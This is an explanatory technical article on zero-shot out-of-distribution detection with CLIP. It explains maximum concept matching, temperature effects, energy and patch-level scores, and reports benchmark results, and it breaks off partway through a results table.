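# Zero-shot out-of-distribution detection with image-text similarity

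## What CLIP computes and how detectors are tested

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of a classifier's categories. For example, an image classifier whose only categories are cat and dog breeds will label a photograph of a tractor as one of those breeds, and may give that breed a high probability. An OOD detector works alongside the classifier and flags the tractor as belonging to none of the categories.

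For most of the field's history, detectors needed photographs of the familiar categories, but since 2021 researchers have also built detectors that need only the categories' names. These detectors use vision-language models, which place images and text in one space so that a program can measure how well a phrase fits a picture. Most of this work uses a single model, CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the papers at the main conferences for *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* and found that other vision-language models rarely appear.

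### From pictures and phrases to a similarity

CLIP has two neural networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a text encoder that turns a phrase into a list of the same length. In ViT-B/16, a version that many detection papers use, the image encoder cuts the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and each embedding has 512 numbers. The two encoders work separately until the last step, which computes the similarity *s* between the embeddings. This similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Because the encoders are separate, detection takes little computation. A user embeds the class names once and then runs each new image through the image encoder once.

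OpenAI trained both encoders together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the web, as the paper that introduced CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), explains. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, a paper on grading image captions with CLIP, describe the collection: 500,000 search queries, made up of common words, word pairs and names, with up to 20,000 pairs for each query. Nobody sorted the images into categories. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs, computes the similarity of every image *i* with every text *j*, and adjusts the encoders to lower this loss:

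$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

The fraction is the probability of picking the true text for image *i* out of all N texts, and the loss falls as that probability rises. A second term does the same with images and texts swapped, and the final loss is the average of the two. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each true text was compared with 32,767 others. A small temperature τ magnifies differences between similarities before the exponential. Training adjusted τ along with the encoders, starting from 0.07 with a minimum of 0.01, which is about its value in the released models.

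Classification by name reuses this computation with class names in place of captions. The user writes each name into a short text, called a prompt, such as "a photo of a dog". The text encoder embeds the K prompts, the image encoder embeds the picture, and the class with the highest similarity is the answer. A softmax, the same kind of fraction as in the loss, turns the K similarities into probabilities that sum to one:

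$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

The wording of the prompt matters, partly because web captions are seldom one word long and partly because class names can be ambiguous. "Boxer" can mean a dog or an athlete, so OpenAI added "a type of pet" to its prompts for pet breeds. Averaging the embeddings of several prompts also helps. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a larger CLIP model on a task with 1,000 classes. Using five templates, such as "a blurry photo of a [class name]", cut the share of OOD images that the detector let through from 38.17% to 35.23%. OpenAI's set of 80 templates did slightly worse than the five.

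The softmax depends only on the differences between similarities, so its probabilities don't reflect how badly an image fits all the class names. Suppose an image of a tractor has similarities of 0.19, 0.18 and 0.17 to the prompts for beagle, pug and Siamese cat (the numbers are invented). With the temperature τ at 0.01, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, so a cosine difference of 0.01 produces a marked preference for beagle. With τ at 1, they are 33.7%, 33.3% and 33.0%. At either temperature, adding 0.1 to every similarity would not change the probabilities.

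### Why a good match reaches only 0.3

CLIP's similarities occupy a narrow band, which makes it hard to reject an image simply because its highest similarity is low. Matching pairs typically reach only about 0.3, and mismatched pairs about 0.1. Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative value and generally saw a range from about zero to 0.4, while Ming and colleagues put nearly all values between 0.1 and 0.3. In four caption datasets, *Modest-Align* (2025) found that the similarities of matching pairs, divided by τ, were concentrated around 30, which is a cosine of about 0.3 at CLIP's usual temperature.

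The range of similarity scores narrows further when all the images and texts come from one field. *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards Through Synthetic Images* (2026) measured 22,200 mismatched pairs of construction-safety texts and generated images. Their mean similarity was 0.178, with a standard deviation of 0.044, while matching pairs averaged only about 0.24. A mismatched text about the same sort of scene is still partly right, and the scores for matching and mismatched pairs overlapped heavily. Detectors face the same difficulty when unfamiliar images resemble familiar ones.

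The ceiling is low because of how CLIP is trained. The loss rewards the true text for scoring higher than the other texts, and Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, point out that a true pair can do this at a cosine far below 1. Image and text embeddings stay in separate regions of the space, which is called the modality gap. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, separated all the images from all the captions in the MS-COCO validation set using only two of the 512 coordinates. Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, show that two images are much more similar to each other than an image is to a text. They found almost the same pattern in SigLIP2, a related model whose training also compares images with images, so the gap is probably not peculiar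 to CLIP. A detector's score of 0.3 is therefore a good match between an image and a phrase, though it would be a poor one between two images.

### What counts as out-of-distribution, and as zero-shot

In older work, an image was out-of-distribution (OOD) if it came from a different distribution than the model's training images. That definition fails for CLIP, whose 400 million image-text training pairs surely include tractors. Ming and colleagues therefore define the term by the user's list of classes. An in-distribution (ID) class is one on the list, an ID image shows one of these classes, and an OOD image shows none of them, even if CLIP's pretraining data included similar images. Whether that earlier exposure explains the detectors' success is a separate question. The tractor is OOD for the pet classifier and becomes ID as soon as the user adds "tractor" to the list. A pencil sketch of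 a beagle stays ID because it differs in style, not meaning.

The meaning of "zero-shot" varies between papers. In the CLIP paper, it means doing well on a dataset without training on any examples from it. Ming and colleagues use it for detection without training on ID images, and their own method involves no training beyond CLIP's. Miyai and colleagues require that a method use no ID images in training or at inference, but they allow training on other data. This definition includes CLIPN, which adds a text encoder for prompts containing "no" and trains it on a large set of captioned web images. A stricter definition would also exclude methods that adapt to unlabelled test images as they arrive, since some of those images are ID.

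Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, object to dividing methods into zero-shot and few-shot, because the division counts only images. Several zero-shot detectors, including the first ones, also use names for the unseen classes. The objection seems fair, since a detector with "tractor" on a list of things to reject has an easier task than one given only the breeds. In all the various usages, a zero-shot method trains on no images of the ID classes, but readers have to check what else each method uses.

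### Scores and error rates

A detector gives each image a score, with higher values meaning "more likely ID". It accepts the image if the score is at least a threshold λ and rejects it otherwise. Researchers mostly compare detectors by two measures, illustrated here with ten images. Suppose five ID images score 0.92, 0.85, 0.80, 0.71 and 0.48, and five OOD images score 0.60, 0.52, 0.40, 0.33 and 0.15.

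AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. Five ID images and five OOD images make 25 pairs. The four highest-scoring ID images score higher than all five OOD images, which accounts for 20 pairs, and the fifth, at 0.48, scores higher than three of them. The AUROC is therefore 23/25, or 92%. A detector that scored images at random would get 50%.

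FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images, so lower is better. With only five ID images, reaching 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold must drop to 0.48. The detector then accepts two of the five OOD images, those at 0.60 and 0.52, and the FPR95 is 40%. Without the ID image that scored 0.48, the threshold could be 0.71 and the detector would accept no OOD images. Because a few low-scoring ID images can raise FPR95 this much, a detector with a good AUROC often has a high FPR95.

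AUROC and FPR95 make a detector look better than it would be in use, partly because neither depends on how rare OOD images are. If 10 images in 1,000 are OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 40% correctly rejects 6 of them and wrongly rejects about 50 of the other 990. Both measures also leave out the difficulty of setting a threshold in advance, since AUROC covers all thresholds and FPR95 takes its threshold from the test set. Ming and colleagues choose λ so that 95% of ID images score above it, but a user who has only a list of class names has no ID images to set it with.

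### The standard tests

The usual benchmark uses ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, as ID data. The OOD images come from four other collections: iNaturalist (living things), SUN and Places (both scenes) and Textures (surfaces and patterns). Researchers use all of Textures, but usually only 110 plant classes from iNaturalist and 50 categories each from SUN and Places. Ming and colleagues follow this selection too. None of the selected classes is an ImageNet-1k category, but because the filter works on category names, individual pictures may still contain ImageNet-1k objects. For example, a landscape filed under its type of scenery may include a tractor, which is an ImageNet-1k class.

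Detectors are also tested on smaller ID sets, including Stanford-Cars (car models), Food-101 (dishes) and Oxford-Pet (cat and dog breeds), with the same four collections as OOD data. These tests are close to solved. Ming and colleagues used maximum concept matching (MCM), which scores an image by its largest softmax value over the class names. They measured an average FPR95 of 0.08% for Stanford-Cars, 1.70% for Oxford-Pet and 1.86% for Food-101, against 42.74% for ImageNet-1k with the same CLIP model. Good results on the smaller sets are weak evidence of a good detector, because the ID and OOD images are easy to tell apart, such as a car and a meadow.

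To make a harder test, the same researchers built two small sets from ImageNet. ImageNet-10 has ten classes, including Swiss mountain dog, horse and container ship, modelled on those of CIFAR-10, an older benchmark of tiny pictures. ImageNet-20 has twenty classes, such as timber wolf, zebra and canoe, that are close to the ImageNet-10 classes in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Each set serves as OOD data for the other. Researchers call such cases near-OOD, as opposed to far-OOD, because the unfamiliar classes are close in meaning to the familiar ones.

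OOD images are harder to detect when they are close in meaning to the ID classes. With ImageNet-10 as ID, the FPR95 of MCM rises from 0.33% on the four usual collections to 5.00% on ImageNet-20. That is still far below the 42.74% with ImageNet-1k as ID, where Miyai and colleagues describe the OOD images as semantically far. The length of the class list evidently matters at least as much as distance in meaning, because at least one of 1,000 names will fit almost any picture fairly well. Papers also differ on which datasets count as near-OOD. Li and colleagues include iNaturalist and reserve "far" for sets such as Textures and MNIST (handwritten digits), so "near-OOD" averages from two papers may cover different images.

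### The vision-only scores

Name-based detectors compete with older scores that use images alone. Five of them recur in the comparisons:

- Maximum softmax probability is the highest class probability that a trained classifier gives the image.
- The energy score is τ times the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the classifier's raw outputs (its logits) divided by τ.
- The Mahalanobis score is the negative distance from the image's features to the nearest class average, on a scale that allows for how the features of ID images spread and correlate.
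- The nearest-neighbour score is the negative distance from the image's features to those of the k-th closest ID training image.
- ViM (virtual-logit matching) measures how much of the image's feature vector lies outside the main directions of variation among ID images, turns that amount into the logit of an imaginary extra class, and counts a high probability for this class as evidence that the image is OOD.

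All five methods need ID images, and maximum softmax probability, energy and ViM also need a classifier. To run these on CLIP, researchers commonly use labelled ID images to train a linear probe, which is a linear classifier on CLIP's frozen image features. For Oxford-Pet, this takes about 100 labelled photographs of each breed, whereas a name-based detector needs the names of the 37 breeds. The energy formula also has a name-based version, which uses CLIP's image-text similarities in place of the logits and needs neither ID images nor a trained classifier.

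## Maximum concept matching: softmax over class-name similarities

Maximum concept matching (MCM) is a version of maximum softmax probability that uses CLIP's similarities between an image and the class names instead of a trained classifier's outputs. Ming and colleagues introduced it in 2022, and it is still a common baseline. For example, *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses MCM as the default score for all the methods it compares.

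### The formula and the procedure

For an image whose similarities to the K class names are $s_1, \dots, s_K$, the score is

$$S_{\text{MCM}} = \max_{k}\frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

with the temperature τ set to 1. The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Write each class name into the prompt "this is a photo of a [class name]" and embed the K prompts. This happens once per list.
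2. Embed the new image and compute its cosine with each prompt.
3. Apply the softmax to the K cosines and keep the largest probability.
4. If that probability is at least the threshold λ, accept the image and give it the label of the most similar class. Otherwise reject it as OOD.

Apart from the temperature, this is the formula that CLIP uses for classification. CLIP's temperature ended training at the permitted minimum. *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (2024) found a value of exactly 0.01 in every CLIP model it examined. MCM uses τ = 1, which is a hundred times higher. Changing the temperature doesn't change which class has the highest probability, but it changes the score a great deal. At τ = 1, all K probabilities are nearly equal, so the detector relies on small differences between them.

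### What the score measures

Dividing the numerator and denominator by the numerator gives a form that is easier to read:

$$S_{\text{MCM}} = \frac{1}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-(s_{\max}-s_j)/\tau}}$$

Each exponent contains the gap between the best match and one of the names. Since nearly all of CLIP's similarities lie between 0.1 and 0.3, these gaps seldom exceed 0.2. For a number *x* that small, $e^{-x}$ is close to 1 − *x*, so at τ = 1 or above the sum is roughly K minus the total of the gaps divided by τ. This leads to

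$$S_{\text{MCM}} \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1+\frac{s_{\max}-\bar{s}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the image's mean similarity over all K names. MCM therefore ranks images by how far the best match stands above the average match.

Two invented images with K = 4 show the effect:

| | Similarities | Maximum | Mean | Maximum − mean | MCM at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.29, 0.18, 0.17, 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.273 |
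| Image B | 0.29, 0.28, 0.27, 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.275 | 0.015 | 0.254 |

Image A fits one name and none of the others, while image B fits all four about equally well. The highest similarity alone doesn't distinguish them, but MCM gives image A the higher score. The approximation gives 0.2725 and 0.2538, so it loses very little accuracy here. Like any softmax, MCM depends only on the differences between similarities, so an image with similarities of 0.19, 0.08, 0.07 and 0.06 also scores 0.273.

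The approximation also explains why the exact temperature hardly matters once it is high enough. K and τ are the same for every image, so they rescale the scores without reordering them, and AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order. Ming and colleagues tried τ = 1 and τ = 10 with ImageNet-100 (100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes) as ID and iNaturalist as OOD, and got similar results. They also report similar results for temperatures from 0.5 to 100.

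Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, had already made this kind of expansion for ordinary trained classifiers. They showed that at high temperatures the softmax score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the largest output and the rest, and that raising the temperature further stops helping, which happened above about 100 in their experiments. This fits the CLIP result because CLIP's classification outputs are cosines multiplied by 100, so using τ = 1 on the cosines is the same as using a temperature of 100 on those outputs.

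### Why CLIP's own temperature works worse

At τ = 0.01 the exponential makes distant names negligible, so the score depends on the gap between the best match and the next-closest names. This is a problem when the list contains similar classes. Suppose it includes husky and malamute, and a photograph of a husky has similarities of 0.29 and 0.285 to those two names and 0.15 to two others. At τ = 1 the photograph scores 0.268, above image B. At τ = 0.01 it scores 0.62 and image B scores 0.64, which reverses the order. At the low temperature, uncertainty between two ID classes lowers the score and makes the image look OOD, even though it is ID whichever class is correct.

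Ming and Li (2023), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*, compared MCM with the same softmax score at CLIP's default temperature. Their FPR95 results for CLIP without any fine-tuning, averaged over the four usual OOD collections, are:

| ID classes | MCM | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford-Cars | 0.11% | 14.60% |
| Oxford-Pet | 3.02% | 28.00% |
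| Food-101 | 3.03% | 14.07% |
| Caltech-101 (varied objects) | 15.28% | 17.88% |

The default temperature does much worse on cars, pets and food, where many classes are similar, and only slightly worse on Caltech-101, whose classes are diverse. Similar class names would produce this pattern. Liang and colleagues observed a related effect in trained classifiers. For a photograph of a dog, the output for "cat" was close to the output for "dog", while the output for "truck" was far lower. At lower temperatures, this uneven spread lowered the scores of ID images.

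Other ways of summarising the K similarities also perform poorly. On ImageNet-1k, Ming and colleagues tried a score based on the gap between the highest and second-highest similarity, which had an FPR95 of 89.19%. ImageNet-1k has many closely related classes, so this gap is often small for ID images. The variance of the similarities did somewhat better, at 78.11%, but was still far worse than MCM's 42.74%. With 1,000 names, one strong match barely changes the variance but is fully reflected in the difference between the maximum and the mean.

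The literature gives conflicting advice about tuning. Ming and Li write that τ has to be tuned for each dataset, and in the medical comparison it also depends on the dataset. A user with only class names has nothing to tune on, but there seems to be little need, given the flat results from 0.5 to 100. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2025) extends MCM by adding prompts such as "an unrelated object" to the denominator, and also finds that τ = 1 gives strong and stable results across several CLIP-like models. But this value doesn't suit every score. The score in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024), which compares each image with a large set of unrelated words as well as the class names, works best at τ = 0.01.

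### The theorem on false positives

Ming and colleagues also give a proof that the softmax helps. It starts from their observation that an OOD image tends to have about the same cosine similarity to every class name. They attribute this to contrastive training, which spreads embeddings evenly, and to the fact that evenly spread points in hundreds of dimensions are almost equally far apart.

Their assumption makes this precise. Take an OOD image's second-highest similarity, $s_{(2)}$, and average its distance from the similarities of all the names except the best match. The assumption is that some number δ exceeds this average for every OOD image. The theorem then compares MCM, with threshold λ, to the plain maximum similarity, with threshold $\lambda_0$. It concludes that MCM accepts no more OOD images than the plain maximum does whenever τ is greater than

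$$T = \frac{\lambda\,(K-1)\,(\lambda_0+\delta-s_{(2)})}{K\lambda-1}$$

The proof is short. If MCM accepts an OOD image, the sum of the exponentials in the rewritten formula is below 1/λ. Because $e^{x}$ is never less than 1 + *x*, the gaps between the best match and the other names must then add up to more than (K − 1/λ)τ. The assumption limits how much of that total can come from differences among the other names, so the rest must come from the best match itself, which has to satisfy

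$$s_{\max} > s_{(2)}-\delta+\frac{(K-1/\lambda)\,\tau}{K-1}$$

When τ exceeds T, the right-hand side is greater than $\lambda_0$, so the plain maximum would also accept every OOD image that MCM accepts.

The algebra is correct, but the guarantee is weaker than it appears. The assumption alone excludes almost nothing, because cosines can differ by at most 2 and so some δ always satisfies it. It is informative only if it holds for a small δ. T also depends on $s_{(2)}$, which varies from image to image, so a single T covers all OOD images only if it allows for the lowest $s_{(2)}$ among them.

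The dependence on λ is a bigger difficulty, because λ itself changes with τ. Let *g* be the amount by which the best match stands above the average for an ID image exactly at the threshold. By the earlier approximation, Kλ − 1 is about *g*/τ, and substituting this into the formula gives

$$T \approx \tau\,\frac{\lambda_0+\delta-s_{(2)}}{g}$$

Raising the temperature τ therefore raises T in nearly the same proportion, so a user can't satisfy the condition just by choosing a large τ. The condition in effect requires *g* to be greater than $\lambda_0+\delta-s_{(2)}$, which depends on the images and the class list.

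To check the condition in practice, the researchers read approximate values off their plots for ImageNet-100 and iNaturalist: $\lambda_0$ ≈ 0.26, δ ≈ 0.03, $s_{(2)}$ ≈ 0.23 and λ ≈ 0.011. With K = 100, these give T ≈ 0.65, which is below the τ = 1 they used, so they conclude that MCM is provably better there. But the rounded values are too imprecise to settle whether the theorem applies, because the denominator of T, Kλ − 1, is only about 0.1. If λ were 0.0105, which also rounds to 0.011, the denominator would halve and T would be about 1.25, so the condition would fail. With the other values fixed, it holds only if λ is above roughly 0.0106. Even with λ at 0.011, an OOD image whose second-highest similarity is 0.19 instead of 0.23 raises T to 1.09.

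The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so MCM isn't necessarily worse when the condition fails. The measured FPR95 is better evidence, and on this pair of datasets it was 22.6 percentage points lower with the softmax than with the plain maximum. On Oxford-Pet, though, the plain maximum has the lower average FPR95 (0.14% against 1.70%), so the theorem's condition must fail for some of those images.

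### Results on short and long class lists

Ming and colleagues tested MCM with CLIP ViT-B/16 on eight lists of ID classes, always with the same four OOD collections. The averages, in order of list length, are:

| ID classes | Number of classes | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | 10 | 0.33% | 99.78% |
| ImageNet-20 | 20 | 2.60% | 99.32% |
| Oxford-Pet | 37 | 1.70% | 99.62% |
| ImageNet-100 | 100 | 32.58% | 94.48% |
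| Food-101 | 101 | 1.86% | 99.43% |
| Stanford-Cars | 196 | 0.08% | 99.89% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 200 | 7.09% | 98.66% |
| ImageNet-1k | 1,000 | 42.74% | 90.77% |

Among the four ImageNet lists, detection gets steadily harder as classes are added. But length alone can't be the reason, because 196 car models give almost no errors while 100 assorted ImageNet classes give many. The breadth of the list seems to matter more. A meadow is unlike any car, however many are listed, but 100 random classes probably include something associated with meadows.

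Adding classes affects the scores in two ways, only one of which is harmful. The harmless effect is that all scores shrink towards 1/K. The largest of K probabilities that sum to one can't be less than 1/K, and at τ = 1 it is never much more. With 1,000 classes, an image whose similarity to its best-matching name is 0.2 higher than to every other name scores only 0.00122, against a minimum of 0.001. This is harmless because shrinking all the scores by the same factor doesn't change their order.

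Adding class names makes detection harder because it narrows the gap between the best matches of ID and OOD images. An ID image's similarity to its true class stays the same when the list grows, while an OOD image's best match can only rise, since each new name is another possible match. Trained classifiers have a similar problem. In *MOS* (2021), the FPR95 of maximum softmax probability rose from 17.34% to 76.94% as the number of ImageNet classes used for training went from 50 to 1,000.

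A larger CLIP model helps on ImageNet-1k, but unevenly:

| OOD images | FPR95, ViT-B/16 | FPR95, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.91% | 28.38% |
| SUN | 37.59% | 29.00% |
| Places | 44.69% | 35.42% |
| Textures | 57.77% | 59.88% |
| Average | 42.74% | 38.17% |

The average AUROC rises from 90.77% to 91.49%. Most of the improvement comes from the two scene datasets, while performance on Textures gets slightly worse. When Lee and colleagues plotted CLIP's image embeddings in two dimensions, the Textures images lay close to the ImageNet ones. This would explain why they are hard to reject, though a two-dimensional plot is only rough evidence.

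The larger model is also the better classifier, with 73.28% accuracy on ImageNet-1k against 67.01%. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) applied MCM to many CLIP models on five difficult OOD sets and found a strong correlation between ID accuracy and OOD detection performance among models trained on data from the same source. The source of the training data mattered more than its quantity. A user could reasonably choose the more accurate of two CLIP models whose training data came from the same source, but this rule is less safe when the sources differ.

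MCM also handles two kinds of misleading image fairly well. With ImageNet-20 as ID and the related classes of ImageNet-10 as OOD, its FPR95 is 12.91%, compared with 5.00% when the sets are swapped. In the other test, the ID images come from Waterbirds, which consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The OOD images have the same kinds of background but no birds, so a detector that relied on scenery would accept them, whereas MCM accepts 5.87% of them.

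### Averaging prompts

Averaging the embeddings of several prompts still leaves one text embedding per class, so detection is as fast as with a single prompt. Using ViT-L/14 on ImageNet-1k, Ming and colleagues cut FPR95 from 38.17% to 35.23% with five templates: the plain "a photo of a [class name]" and variants for blurry, large, small and multiple objects. This reduction was about two thirds as large as that from switching from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14, and it required almost no extra computation. Averaging several templates also raised classification accuracy, by about 2 points for ViT-B/16 and 3 for ViT-L/14.

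Lee and colleagues found that their extended version of MCM was robust to image noise but highly sensitive to prompt wording. Small differences between papers' results are therefore hard to interpret unless the papers used the same prompt templates.

### Choosing a threshold without ID images

MCM still needs a threshold. Researchers usually set it from the scores of ID images, which a user with only class names doesn't have. Lee and colleagues say they choose their threshold from the desired point on the ROC curve during evaluation, which requires test images already labeled as ID or OOD.

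Reusing a threshold from another task doesn't work. The ImageNet-100 threshold of 0.011 would reject every image on a list of 1,000 classes and accept every image on a list of ten, where no score can be below 0.1. Multiplying the scores by K would correct for the number of classes, but the typical gap between the best and average match also depends on which classes are listed. A photograph of a beagle fits the names of other dog breeds fairly well, so its best match stands out less on a list of breeds than on a list of unrelated objects.

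A small sample of ID images would be enough to set a rough threshold. With 100 images, the user could set λ to the sixth-lowest score, which would accept 95 of them. This would require no class labels or training, but the method would no longer be zero-shot in the strict sense of using no ID images.

The threshold λ can also be set using unlabelled test images. *TTL* (2026), which describes a detector that continues to learn while in use, relies on the scores forming two humps, one for ID images and one for OOD images. It chooses the λ that minimises the variance of the scores above it plus the variance of the scores below it. Applied to the ten scores used earlier to illustrate AUROC, this rule puts the threshold between 0.60 and 0.71, which accepts four of the five ID images and rejects all five OOD images.

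Half of those ten images are OOD, which makes the split easy to find. If only one image in a hundred were OOD, the second hump in the scores might be too small to notice. If none were, the rule would still divide the ID images into two groups and reject the lower-scoring group. The user also needs a batch of test images to set the threshold, so the first image can't be classified when it arrives.

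## Maximum-similarity, energy and patch-level scores

MCM is one of several ways to turn an image's K similarities into a score. Two simpler ones, the max-logit score and the energy score, come from research on trained classifiers and apply to CLIP if similarities replace logits. On ImageNet-1k, both perform clearly worse than MCM.

### From the maximum to the mean

For CLIP, the max-logit score is the image's highest similarity to any class name, $s_{\max}$. The energy score is

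$$S_{\text{energy}} = \tau\log\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau} = s_{\max} + \tau\log\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-(s_{\max}-s_j)/\tau}$$

The second form shows what happens at low temperatures. Its sum is at least 1, because the best match contributes exactly 1, and at most K. The energy therefore lies between $s_{\max}$ and $s_{\max}+\tau\log K$, and it approaches $s_{\max}$ as τ falls to 0. At high temperatures, $e^{s_j/\tau}$ is close to $1+s_j/\tau$, which leads to

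$$S_{\text{energy}} \approx \tau\log K + \bar{s}$$

The first term is the same for every image, so at high temperatures energy ranks images by their mean similarity to the class names.

A high mean similarity is a poor sign that an image is familiar. For example, image A from the previous section fits one of four names well, while image B fits all four about equally.

| | Maximum | Energy, τ = 0.01 | Energy, τ = 1 | MCM, τ = 1 |
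|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.29 | 0.2900 | 1.588 | 0.273 |
| Image B | 0.29 | 0.2944 | 1.661 | 0.254 |

The maximum can't separate the two images. Energy ranks image B first at both temperatures because each of B's near-matches adds to the sum. These additions can be large on a long list. With 1,000 names and τ at 0.01, they can raise the energy by up to 0.069, about a third of the range that CLIP's similarities normally cover.

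Energy has one advantage over a softmax at CLIP's own temperature. A second plausible ID class raises the energy but lowers the softmax score. The husky photograph that also resembles a malamute has an energy of 0.2947 at τ = 0.01, just above image B's, but its softmax score at that temperature is below image B's.

MCM and energy are closely related:

$$S_{\text{MCM}} = e^{(s_{\max}-S_{\text{energy}})/\tau}$$

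MCM thus measures how far the maximum similarity exceeds the energy, and the subtraction cancels any offset shared by an image's similarities to all the names. This offset may be noise, if the image happens to lie closer to text in general, or useful evidence, if the image fits every name badly.

### Broad and narrow class lists

On ImageNet-1k the offset appears to be mostly noise. Ming and colleagues measured the raw maximum and MCM with the same CLIP model. Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, list zero-shot energy among their baselines, and their average for MCM, 90.82%, is almost the same as the earlier one. The AUROC values are:

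| OOD images | Maximum similarity | Energy | MCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 89.31% | 85.09% | 94.61% |
| SUN | 87.43% | 84.24% | 92.57% |
| Places | 85.95% | 83.38% | 89.77% |
| Textures | 71.68% | 65.56% | 86.11% |
| Average | 83.59% | 79.57% | 90.77% |

The gaps are largest on Textures. The average FPR95 is 69.08% for the maximum-similarity score and 82.21% for the energy score, so with the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, an energy detector also accepts about four in five OOD images.

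The ranking changes on some of the narrower lists that Ming and colleagues tested:

| ID classes | Maximum: FPR95 | Maximum: AUROC | MCM: FPR95 | MCM: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford-Cars | 0.07% | 99.98% | 0.08% | 99.89% |
| Oxford-Pet | 0.14% | 99.95% | 1.70% | 99.62% |
| Food-101 | 2.37% | 99.28% | 1.86% | 99.43% |
| ImageNet-10 | 2.22% | 99.46% | 0.33% | 99.78% |
| ImageNet-20 | 13.93% | 97.71% | 2.60% | 99.32% |

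The raw maximum and MCM perform almost equally on car models, but the raw maximum makes fewer errors on pet breeds. This is probably because an image of a meadow or a kitchen matches every breed name poorly, and MCM discards that information while the raw maximum keeps it. On Food-101, the raw maximum has the lower FPR95 on three of the four OOD collections, but on Textures its FPR95 is 8.33%, compared with 4.04% for MCM.

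*TAG*, by Liu and Zach, reports a second exception, with CIFAR-100 (tiny images in 100 categories) as ID data. With CLIP ViT-L/14, the raw maximum reached an average AUROC of 83.46%, against 79.99% for energy and 79.13% for MCM. The comparison probably understates MCM's performance, since every method was run at τ = 0.01. Results also varied widely between datasets. The maximum scored much higher on Places (92.39% against 62.58%) but much lower on LSUN, another collection of scenes (62.72% against 84.12%).

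Liu and Zach also weaken the assumption behind the theorem that favours the softmax. Their version assumes that the similarities have a lower bound, which cosines always do. But they caution that raising τ controls only how many OOD images the detector accepts, not how many ID images it keeps. The theorem therefore doesn't show that MCM is better in general, and the results on pets and cars suggest that it isn't.

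### Why trained classifiers behave differently

For classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, energy generally beats the softmax. Ming and colleagues found this even for linear probes on CLIP's image features, and they attribute the reversal to training. Cross-entropy heavily penalises nearly equal logits, so training pushes the correct logit far above the rest. The softmax then exaggerates the classifier's confidence, including on images where its confidence should be low.

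In an invented example, a classifier gives an ID image logits of 18, 4 and 3 and an OOD image logits of 9, 1 and 0. At τ = 1 both images have a top probability above 99.9%, so the softmax barely distinguishes them. Their energies are 18 and 9, because energy reflects the overall size of the logits, which the softmax discards.

Nearly all of CLIP's similarities fall between 0.1 and 0.3, so they differ little in size. CLIP also wasn't trained to push in-distribution (ID) images away from the other names on the user's list. A small gap between the best match and the average distinguishes an ID image, and subtracting the offset makes that gap easier to see.

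### Matching patches as well as whole images

All the scores so far use one embedding for the whole image, which is a problem when a picture contains several objects. For example, most ImageNet photographs of stretchers also show people. CLIP's image encoder pools information from all parts of the picture, regardless of which objects are on the user's list, so the people reduce the stretcher's influence on the embedding and MCM may reject the image.

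Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GL-MCM*, add a second score for parts of the image. ViT-B/16 works on a grid of 14 by 14 patches. Their method skips the final pooling and projects each patch's features into the space shared with text, which gives a similarity $s_{ik}$ between patch *i* and class name *k*. It then applies the softmax within each patch, takes the highest value over all patches and names, and adds this to the ordinary score with a weight *w*:

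$$S_{\text{GL-MCM}} = S_{\text{MCM}} + w\,\max_{i,k}\frac{e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

The temperature is 1, as in MCM. Users can adjust the weight to control how readily a small ID object in a mixed scene makes the whole image count as ID. The weight is 0.5 for ImageNet-1k, where one object usually dominates, and 1 for more crowded pictures.

To test crowded pictures, Miyai and colleagues selected images from two collections, MS-COCO and Pascal-VOC, that show objects of a single ID class together with objects of at least one OOD class. The results for all three ID sets are:

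| ID images | MCM: FPR95 | GL-MCM: FPR95 | MCM: AUROC | GL-MCM: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 42.74% | 35.25% | 90.77% | 91.51% |
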